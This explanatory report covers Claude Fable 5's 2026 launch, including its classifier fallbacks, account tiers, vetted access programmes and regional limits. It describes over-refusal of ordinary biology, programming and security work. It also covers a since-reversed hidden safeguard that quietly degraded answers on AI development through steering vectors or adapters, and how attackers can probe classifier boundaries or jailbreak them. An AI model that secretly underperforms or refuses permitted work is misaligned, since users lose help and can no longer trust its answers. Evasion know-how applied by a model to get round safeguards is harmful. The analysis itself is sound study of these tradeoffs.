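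Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners, but different classifiers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Three of the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. A request that triggered one of them went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

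The cybersecurity check has two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Because the check keeps running during a task, a long job can start on one model and finish on another. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in attacking the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

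At launch, the consequence of a flag depended on the surface.

| Surface | What happens to a flagged request | What the user or developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers it automatically | A notice naming that model |
| API, by default | Nothing answers it | A refusal with a category, such as "cyber" |
| API, with fallback switched on | A designated model answers it | The switch, recorded in the response |
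| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers it, and users can't change this | An event logged for each switch |

Both defaults have a rationale. Someone chatting in an app usually wants an answer, even one from a weaker model. A developer who has tested a product only with Fable 5 may prefer a clear refusal to an answer from an untested model.

Anthropic has since refined the arrangement in its apps. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, which may trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. The fallback model now also depends on the topic, with Opus 5 handling biology requests and Opus 4.8 handling offensive cybersecurity requests. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning get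 no fallback.

In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed essentially the same as Mythos 5 in the rest. That average is a poor guide for any particular profession. At launch, Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a fallback, so this might have happened to a biologist in nearly every session and to a novelist in none.

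Programmers were somewhere in between. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks done through a command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8, even though the test is not about security. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. If the classifiers had flagged attempts at random and Opus 4.8 had scored as usual on them, Fable 5 should have got about

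0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score is 2.6 points lower. Chance may explain part of the gap. The flagged tasks may also have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when it takes over a half-finished task than when it starts one itself. In the last case, two models that each do a task well alone would do it worse when one takes over from the other partway through.

Few people denied that the launch settings caught too much. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" were rerouted to Opus 4.8.

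The classifier was this broad because good and bad uses of biology can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic said it started with a classifier that blocked almost everything in the field because otherwise it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, so most of the earlier fallbacks must have been for questions that Anthropic now considers acceptable, such as what a blood test result means.

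A refusal can also come when a user urgently needs help. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, asked a leading American model to help it analyse an attack on its systems. The model refused, and Hugging Face turned to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). "Analyzing an attack looks a lot like preparing one," said Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive. He didn't name the American model, so the case is not evidence about Fable 5 in particular. But it shows that defenders can lose a model's help when a classifier acts on the topic of a request without accounting for who is asking or why.

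These complaints were about visible safeguards. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 knew which model had answered, and could rephrase the question, try another company's model or report the mistake.

### The hidden safeguard against frontier development

Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguard against the development of frontier language models from the users it affected. The safeguard covered work on the pipelines that prepare and run a model's initial training, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card but not in the launch post. Willison (2026) quoted the description at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, after the writer Jonathon Ready had pointed it out. Anthropic had written that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and would instead answer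 less effectively.

The card named three methods as examples. The first is prompt modification, in which software changes or adds to the text the model receives, perhaps with an instruction to keep the answer general.

The second method uses steering vectors. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h, called activations. Researchers can find a direction v in those numbers that goes with a certain behaviour, such as giving vague answers, and add it while the model runs:

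h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The weights stay the same, but the model behaves as if it had been inclined that way from the start.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights that the provider can switch on for flagged requests only. In the most common version, an original table of weights W is replaced by

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while B and A might hold 160,000 between them. That is small enough to keep ready beside the main model and apply to one request in thousands.

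Anthropic did not publish which of these methods it used at launch. In the revised card, it described the system only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also said that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and what it called apparent distress in the model, which suggests that making a model somewhat worse at one subject without obviously breaking it took some work. The version it launched did not increase the signs of distress.

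A flagged user got a different model under the name Fable 5, by Cai and colleagues' definition of substitution. However, Anthropic had published the policy, and its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could see a much larger share of their own requests affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of the traffic, it would affect 3%. For nearly all other organisations, the share would be close to zero.

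Anthropic did this because it was concerned about the pace of AI development and did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections. It argued that a rule in the terms of service mainly restrains people who follow such rules, whereas a technical measure also works against "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

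### The critics and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined an Alzheimer's researcher who finds the model "becoming a bit dumb" whenever the work turns to AI. Anthropic maintained that the safeguard was narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

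Some critics objected to the secrecy, and others to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, mainly made the second objection, which an on-screen notice does not address. He pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants it to have. The constitution commits Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argued that the hidden safeguard plausibly broke this commitment from outside the model. Even an honest model could not warn the user that software had changed its prompt, activations or weights unless it could detect the change. Tests of a model's honesty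 are of little use to users if the provider can alter the model afterwards for selected requests.

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June the company published a revised system card, in which requests about frontier development, like the others, fall back to an Opus model. Its changelog records the reversal, but the card no longer contains the original paragraph. The wording survives in copies, including those in Willison's writing, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* and a forum post called *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. The current card still mentions that an earlier safeguard modified the model, but not that Anthropic had expected it to affect 0.03% of traffic.

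The restriction itself stayed. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have liked Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### Whether a hidden safeguard can be narrower

When Anthropic apologized, it also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, so it could release the model sooner and with very few false positives. The company told Goldman that users might now see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

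Notifying users of every block can help an attacker find the point at which a classifier stops firing. Suppose the attacker can reword a forbidden request along a scale from obvious to heavily disguised. If every block comes with a notice, each attempt gives a clear yes or no. Ten attempts, each halving the remaining range, locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the scale (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024), and the attacker can then stay just outside it. To prevent this, the provider has to move the boundary outwards so that it covers even well-disguised requests, but the extra area also contains innocent ones. Anthropic uses such a safety margin in its biology classifier and says that the margin contains content that is very likely benign.

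Without notices, the attacker has to infer a block from the quality of the answers. Suppose that the safeguard reduces the share of answers containing working code from 80% to 60%. By the formula for A/B tests, detecting that drop takes about

16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.2² = 84

answers at each point on the scale, and another 84 for a baseline. Ten steps then need about 920 answers instead of 10. That is a real obstacle for a casual user. For a company that trains frontier models it is a minor expense. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 920 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $460, and such a company already has software to check code automatically. It would also know to look, because Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the system card. Secrecy would therefore have worked least well against the well-resourced competitors that Anthropic was most worried about.

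Anthropic's experience with its cybersecurity classifiers also complicates the argument. Attackers have strong reasons to probe these classifiers, and Anthropic made them visible from the start. It had prepared by running a public bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, on a similar system around Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts produced only two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks and no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all forbidden tasks. But participants had no API access, so they couldn't fully automate their attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way to make Fable 5 answer single questions about attacks within a few hours, and in about two more days extended it to some tasks with several steps. A visible safeguard can thus be fairly robust, but it takes the kind of preparation that Anthropic had apparently not done for frontier development by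 9 June.

Fewer false positives are also not the only thing that matters to users. Let N be the number of innocent requests that a safeguard catches and c the average harm from each. A hidden safeguard does less harm to innocent users only if

N_hidden × c_hidden < N_visible × c_visible

Even if the visible version catches five times as many innocent requests, the hidden version is worse when each of its mistakes does more than five times as much harm, which seems likely in research. With a visible fallback, the user loses a few minutes and perhaps gets a slightly weaker answer. If the model secretly gives poor advice about a training run, a team might spend a week on a bad design or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. The team can't report a mistake it doesn't know about, so Anthropic would lose the reports it relies on to find false positives. Even Anthropic would have had trouble checking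 its expectation of "very few."

There is also harm to people whose requests the safeguard never touches, because they can't rule it out. For most users the worry would be unreasonable. Suppose that 10% of normal answers are poor and 80% of weakened ones are. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, someone who gets a poor answer should put the chance that it was weakened at

(0.0003 × 0.8) / (0.0003 × 0.8 + 0.9997 × 0.1) ≈ 0.24%

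If 30% of an organisation's requests are affected, the same calculation gives 77%. Researchers near the boundary wouldn't have known which group they were in, so they would have had good reason to distrust every disappointing answer about machine learning.

Later events suggest that the choice was mostly about the launch date. By September 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, listed the visible frontier-development classifier among those with low volumes of false positives. A classifier for a rare category can have a low volume even if it is often wrong, because it seldom fires. On the help page for its apps, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the classifier's false positive rate is among its lowest. If that is right, the company took about three months to get a safeguard that is both visible and fairly narrow.

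Anthropic now also charges for requests that this classifier blocks before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Innocent users pay too when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake, though they know what the charge is for. The charges may be too small to deter a wealthy competitor.

In June, Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back, released it with a visible but overly broad safeguard, or released it without this kind of safeguard until a good one was ready. It chose a visible, overly broad safeguard for biology, where the danger was greater and there were far more false positives than in AI research. Most critics of that choice asked for better classifiers. It is hard to see why Anthropic needed to hide the AI research safeguard to spare researchers the same inconvenience.

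### Claude Opus 5.5 and the labels that customers miss

Anthropic extended visible fallback to cheaper models over the summer. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, passes requests that look like cyberattacks to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does, and answers most biology questions itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Opus 5.5 followed in September. Most requests to either model won't trigger a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

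The Opus 5.5 launch got attention mainly for its lower price, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents*, warned that requests could go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. Agents use a model to carry out a task over many steps, so a switch partway through can go unnoticed. The headline is unfair, as Blake half admits, because the API response names the model that answered. API customers also have to turn fallback on, since the default is still a refusal. But Blake is right that companies can easily miss the switch, and Anthropic's documentation shows several ways this can happen.

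The most common mistake is probably that a company's software records the model it requested instead of the model that answered. The two are almost always the same, so the mistake doesn't show up in testing. If a contract or internal policy requires a particular model for a client's data, a log of requested models will show perfect compliance even when an older model answered some of the requests.

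Ordinary monitoring can also miss refusals. Web services report the outcome of a request with a numerical code, and engineers usually set alarms for the codes that mean failure. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic returns code 200, which means success, and notes the refusal inside the response. Software that checks only the code will count an empty answer as a good one. Amazon, which also sells access to Claude, advises customers in AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* to plan for refusals as a primary outcome, because that model refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

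Developers can miss responses from a substitute model if they only count fallback blocks, the markers Anthropic inserts into a response when one model hands over to another. Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over a conversation and sends later messages straight to it. Those later responses have no fallback block, because no model declined anything on that turn. If a classifier fires on the fifth message of a 20-message conversation, and all the messages are sent within the hour, Opus 4.8 may answer 16 messages while only one response contains a fallback block. To find all 16, the developer has to read the field that names the model, or the list of attempts that Anthropic includes with its usage figures.

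Streaming, in which the answer arrives in pieces, creates a similar problem. If the classifier fires partway through, the first piece will already have listed Opus 5.5 as the model, and the correct name will appear only later in the stream. A program that reads the name only at the start will record the wrong model whenever two models wrote the answer.

Whether a flagged request is retried automatically also depends on the cloud platform. Anthropic performs the retry on its own API and on one of the two versions of its service on Google's cloud. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, has a setting that uses this retry and records which model produced each answer, but it ignores the setting and gives a warning on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. A company that moves the same program from one platform to another may therefore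 get refusals where it used to get answers from an older model. It can also get refusals on Anthropic's own API when the fallback model is too busy, so the outcome of a flagged request can depend on other customers' traffic.

Developers who want to avoid surprises can leave fallback off and handle refusals themselves, or name up to three fallback models that they have tested. Using Anthropic's recommended fallbacks is easier, but the company can change them, and the API's list of models does not show each model's full routing. A prompt that reliably produces a well-formed table from Opus 5.5 may produce a slightly different one from Opus 4.8, which could break software that reads the table.

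Anthropic gives the model's name to the developer who called the API, but the people who use the answer may not see it. A patient who reads a summary in a clinic's app, or an analyst whose report came out of a chain of agents, sees the name only if every company in between chooses to pass it on.

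## Account tiers and vetted access

A classifier can be stricter with one account than with another. A security analyst using a work account may get Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse-engineer malware, then have the same request blocked on a personal account, even though both accounts show the same model name.

### Capacity and permission

Accounts differ in capacity, which covers how much text the model accepts, how much reasoning effort it uses, how many requests the user can make and which tools are available. They also differ in permission, meaning which requests the named model will answer for them. A user who is short of capacity can usually wait, pay more or split the job into parts, but these options don't help a user who lacks permission.

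ChatGPT's paid plans differ mostly in capacity. In August 2025, OpenAI's price list showed a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for Pro subscribers. Only the Pro window could hold an entire 60,000-token contract. Plans can also differ in the model's weights, as they do with GPT-6 Pro.

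Anthropic limits access to its strongest models by plan. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan can use Fable and Mythos models only by buying usage credits, while Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on them, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Fable 5.1 defaults to high reasoning effort in Claude Code and medium effort on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company reports most of its benchmark scores at the highest effort available, so results at the default setting probably won't match them.

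When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from keeping Claude's record of its reasoning while editing earlier turns of a conversation, because people had used this to copy the reasoning. Older accounts could still do this with Fable 5.1. Two developers with the same plan and model could therefore have different editing options, depending on when they had signed up.

The type of account can determine a customer's permissions as well as their capacity. Anthropic offers the upper two tiers of its programme for security professionals only to organisations with Enterprise or API accounts, so Pro, Max and Team subscribers can't get them, however well qualified they are.

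### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the system card, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model, because only their policy layers differ.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for the latest pair of models on a test of scientific tasks, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. The gap was wider for the 5.1 models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%.

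Separate names are a fairly honest way to sell one model under two policies, because a customer who reads about Mythos has no reason to expect the same from Fable. But Anthropic had more than two policies in mind. The cybersecurity safeguards and the biology and chemistry safeguards can each be on or off, which makes four combinations.

| Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Who gets this combination | Anthropic's name for it in June 2026 |
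|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Everyone | Fable 5 |
| Off | On | Partners defending critical software | Mythos 5 |
| On | Off | Selected biology researchers (planned) | Fable 5 in one passage, Mythos 5 in another |
| Off | Off | Anthropic's testers, when measuring the model's underlying abilities | Mythos 5 |

In its launch post, Anthropic used two names for the model that researchers in its planned biology programme would receive. It first described the model as "Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed", and further down it promised the same researchers Mythos 5. If Anthropic had kept the Fable name, a scientist in the programme and one outside it could both have selected Fable 5 and asked the same question about a virus, but the first would have received an answer from Fable 5 and the second from Opus 4.8. A statement such as "Fable 5 does not answer advanced virology questions"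 would then have been true for only one of the two accounts.

Anthropic expected some researchers to join "in the coming weeks", but the programme took longer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the looser biology classifier of early August still barred work in virology and toxicology. On 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. All other biologists and chemists had to keep using Opus models for professional work. The same announcement offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, which gave biology labs more capacity but did not lift the restrictions on their work.

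With the 5.1 models, the plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic settled on the Mythos name for it. Under the new description, participants get safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities", which suggests looser rules rather than none. At first only US organisations could take part. By late November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

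Fable therefore has one set of safeguards for all its users, while other model names cover several. "Mythos 5.2" covers at least four policies, one for life scientists and three for different levels of security work. "Opus 5.5" also covers four policies, the standard one for the general public and the same three security levels for vetted security teams.

### How Anthropic vets security professionals

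Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked work into prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Approval lifted the blocks only on high-risk dual uses.

The programme now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access, for up to 75 people, adds exploit development and authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference remain prohibited in every tier.

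Individuals prove their identity with a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and attests that it has security controls such as multi-factor authentication. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must also show evidence of professional standing. For example, a small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access reviews.

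Approval applies to an account rather than a person. Someone with a Claude account and a separate developer account has two organisations in Anthropic's system, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. On a Team plan, approval automatically covers every member, including colleagues who never applied and may not know that their safeguards are looser. In an Enterprise account, nothing changes until an administrator assigns the access to a role.

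If an organisation with developer accounts in the upper two tiers exceeds its seat limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. Adding a 76th person to Red Team Access could therefore cause blocks for the other 75, with no change to the model or its name. A rule change can have a similar effect. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys, the passwords that programs use, so workspaces that still depend on them will have to switch to another login method.

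Anthropic said in the summer that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and offered an appeal form. It now tells rejected applicants to try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. People who fail the identity check get several attempts, and Anthropic says most failures are caused by problems with the photo or the document. An approved user who is still blocked can ask the administrator whether the access is switched on, then check that the work falls within the tier. Even then, some blocks will be classifier errors, which Anthropic says it is still reducing.

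Some people can benefit from Mythos without permission to use it directly. In *Claude Security*, a product that scans a company's code, Mythos finds flaws and suggests patches, but customers can't give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because the riskiest behaviour happens when a malicious user can steer the model. The customer then applies the patch in Claude Code, using whichever models their account normally has. A single repair can therefore use Mythos to find the flaw and a more restricted model to apply the patch.

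### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, with automated identity checks. It later added tiers for people willing to do more to prove they are cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals verify themselves, and companies can request access for a team. OpenAI aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with the expansion, SecurityBrief US reported.

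The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for defensive work and fewer restrictions. This approach differs from Anthropic's. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so GPT-5.4-Cyber is a different model from GPT-5.4 rather than the same model behind looser filters. It also has its own name, so users know which model they have. However, test results for one version carry over less easily to the other, since the extra training could have changed behaviour on subjects unrelated to security.

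Below those tiers, accounts can have different permissions under the ordinary model name. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted requests that looked like risky security work to the older GPT-5.2. Users it had flagged by mistake could regain the newer model, but they had to verify their identity with documents to correct the system's error.

Under OpenAI's terms for the programme, a company's answers and attestations on the application form become part of its contract. A company that misdescribes its work therefore risks breaching the contract as well as losing access.

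OpenAI's arrangements for biology are vaguer. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers "a less restricted version of our services" to select institutions that have service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. It weighs "a range of governance and safety indicators", including biosafety and security controls. On its application page, it asks for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of the proposed users, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A university virology lab could easily meet that last condition, but an independent scientist with the same skills would struggle because they have no institution.

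### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can apply stricter rules to an account without the user requesting them. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day when it is active. If the estimate is under 18, or too uncertain, ChatGPT shows the same model name in the menu but applies stricter rules on subjects including graphic violence, self-harm, and sexual or romantic roleplay.

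Users can see in their account settings whether these protections are on. An adult misidentified as a teenager can restore the normal version by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that checks identities. This is quick for someone who knows about the option and is willing to share a photograph. An adult who notices only that ChatGPT has become more restrictive about a violent novel may well attribute the change to the model rather than to the account's settings.

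A mistake in the other direction is harder to correct, because a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult version and has little reason to complain. OpenAI will therefore receive far more reports from misclassified adults than from misclassified teenagers, and if it judged the system by complaints alone, it would be tempted to loosen it too far. Choosing the stricter version in doubtful cases guards against this, but it also means that more adults get that version by mistake.

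### Versions and terms for governments

Governments can obtain separate models, separate terms or both. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. These models refuse less often when working with classified material, and only people in classified environments can use them. Anthropic can also adjust its usage policy by contract for selected agencies, for instance to allow foreign intelligence analysis.

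An agency's identity is rarely in doubt, and its contract lists what it may do. Deciding how much to permit is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's demand to drop the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The public learned what those limits were because of the dispute. Citizens whom an agency analyzes ordinarily can't find out which terms apply, so they can't report violations.

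Governments also take part in the security programmes. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI. A government team that attacks its own agency's systems to find weaknesses can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it names its leader and confirms that someone with authority approves each test in advance.

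According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they may pass the capabilities on or put them to another use.

### The argument for tiers

Providers defend tiers by pointing out that the same request can be worth answering for one group and not for another. Let b be the benefit of answering an honest request, h the harm of answering a malicious one, and p the probability that the person asking is malicious. Answering does more good than harm on average if

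(1 − p) · b > p · h

In an invented example, a working exploit does 5,000 times as much harm in a malicious user's hands as it does good in a legitimate user's. If 1 in 1,000 of the people who ask for it are malicious, the expected harm is about five times the benefit, and the provider should refuse. If vetting reduces the share to 1 in 100,000, the expected harm falls to a twentieth of the benefit. The example shows why a provider with a single policy has to choose between giving attackers the exploit and refusing it to defenders.

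In the same example, with no tier for honest users, 999 of every 1,000 people refused had a good reason to ask. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and argues that defenders need the strongest tools too. Attackers can use other models, including open-weight ones whose safeguards they can remove, so withholding help from everybody would not keep attackers and defenders equal.

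Vetting lowers p only if the person who passed the check is the one using the account. A criminal who stole the password would get the looser safeguards and appear to be the vetted user. The programme's rules therefore cover passwords, devices and background checks as well as credentials. For the same reason, the programme requires by default that Anthropic keep data from these accounts, so that it can look for misuse afterwards. A law firm or hospital may find that condition harder to accept than the identity check. Some customers can already get an exemption, and Anthropic plans a system in which eligible customers store the data themselves.

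### Objections to tiers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets a stronger model months before its rivals may find flaws and build products that they can't match. The AI companies also profit, since they can sell their most dangerous capabilities while telling the public that only defenders have them.

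Access has widened considerably since then. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview, started in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 more in June. By December, an individual bug hunter with a paid plan could apply for Defense Access. The remaining inequality is mostly in the top tier. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual, and a new firm must first wait a year or earn another credential. In the meantime, it may lose clients to established firms that already have the tool. An applicant's location can also matter.

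The criteria are only partly public. Anthropic describes the evidence it wants in unusual detail, including the names of acceptable certificates, but says less about how it judges applications. In October, its page listed possible reasons for a refusal, including an organisation's legal environment, its customers, or the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. The early December version no longer had that list. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in collaboration with the US government, whose reasons an applicant may never learn.

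Anthropic has reason to keep its full list of warning signs secret, because an impostor could use it to prepare a convincing application. But that doesn't justify rejecting applicants without giving a reason. Anthropic could tell a firm that it doubts the firm's certificates, or that it won't serve that type of customer, without revealing how it detects forgeries. A firm that knew its type was excluded could stop reapplying every seven days.

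Tiers also make published claims easier to misread. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's single requests for help with cyberattacks. An insurer who applied that result to a client with Red Team Access to Opus 5.5 would be assuming the wrong model and the wrong safeguards. Readers can also overestimate what the standard tier offers. Anthropic lists a score of 81.3% for Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known security flaws, but measured it without safeguards, so a standard-tier customer who buys the model for that work may never see such a result.

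## Different service by country and nationality

Even a vetted account can get a different service, or none, because of its owner's nationality or the country they are in. Providers rarely know either for certain. They infer the country from information they collect for other purposes, such as taking payment, and any of it can be wrong.

### How a provider guesses where a user is

Every request arrives from a network address, which the provider looks up in a database that matches blocks of addresses to countries. The lookup takes almost no time and requires nothing from the user. But the address belongs to the last machine the request passed through, which may not be in the user's country. A virtual private network (VPN) passes traffic through a server in a country the user chooses, and some companies send traffic from all their offices through headquarters. If a patient in Brazil uses a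 clinic's app that runs on a server in Virginia, the AI provider receives a request from a Virginia address.

The other signals reflect a person's paperwork more than their location.

| Signal | What it establishes | What makes it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the last machine in the chain is | VPNs, company networks, apps that run on foreign servers |
| Billing country | Where a bank issued the card | Expatriates, company cards, free accounts with no card |
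| App store | The country of the user's Apple or Google account | People who moved but kept their old account, anyone who uses the website instead |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | Rented numbers, people who keep a number after moving |
| Company contract | Where the customer is registered | Staff and contractors in other countries |
| Identity check | Who passed the check, and often their nationality | Shared or stolen accounts, people who have since moved or travelled |

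A provider that combines several signals has to decide what to do when they conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it checks three signals, each of which misses 10% of the people in a blocked country and wrongly places 1% of everyone else there. If the errors are independent, blocking an account when at least one signal places it in the country misses only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the people there, but also blocks 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% of everyone else, which is 3 million people if there are 100 million users elsewhere. Blocking only when all three signals place the account in the country blocks almost nobody by mistake, but misses 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the people there.

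In practice, errors are not independent. Someone determined to get around a block will use a VPN, a foreign card and a foreign number together, while a traveller or recent immigrant will often have conflicting signals. A stricter rule may therefore block more innocent people without stopping many of those determined to get around it.

### What can differ between countries

The most obvious difference is whether a provider offers its service in a country at all. Where the service is available, it may lack a feature offered elsewhere or have an extra one. In early 2026, for example, OpenAI showed advertisements in ChatGPT only in the United States, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US*. OpenAI said the advertising system was separate from the model that writes the answers, so free-plan users in the United States and Canada could get the same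 answers, with advertisements only in the United States.

Differences in content rules are harder to notice, because two users can see the same model name and buttons while only one of them gets a refusal or an incomplete answer on certain subjects. Data handling and hosting can also differ while the answers stay the same. This can matter a great deal to a hospital, because the country where its records are processed can determine which government may demand them. The choice of hosting can also limit the choice of model, as it does with OpenAI's regional processing.

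### The directive of 12 June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it described the model as "available everywhere today". Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company disabled both models for all customers the same day and kept its other models running.

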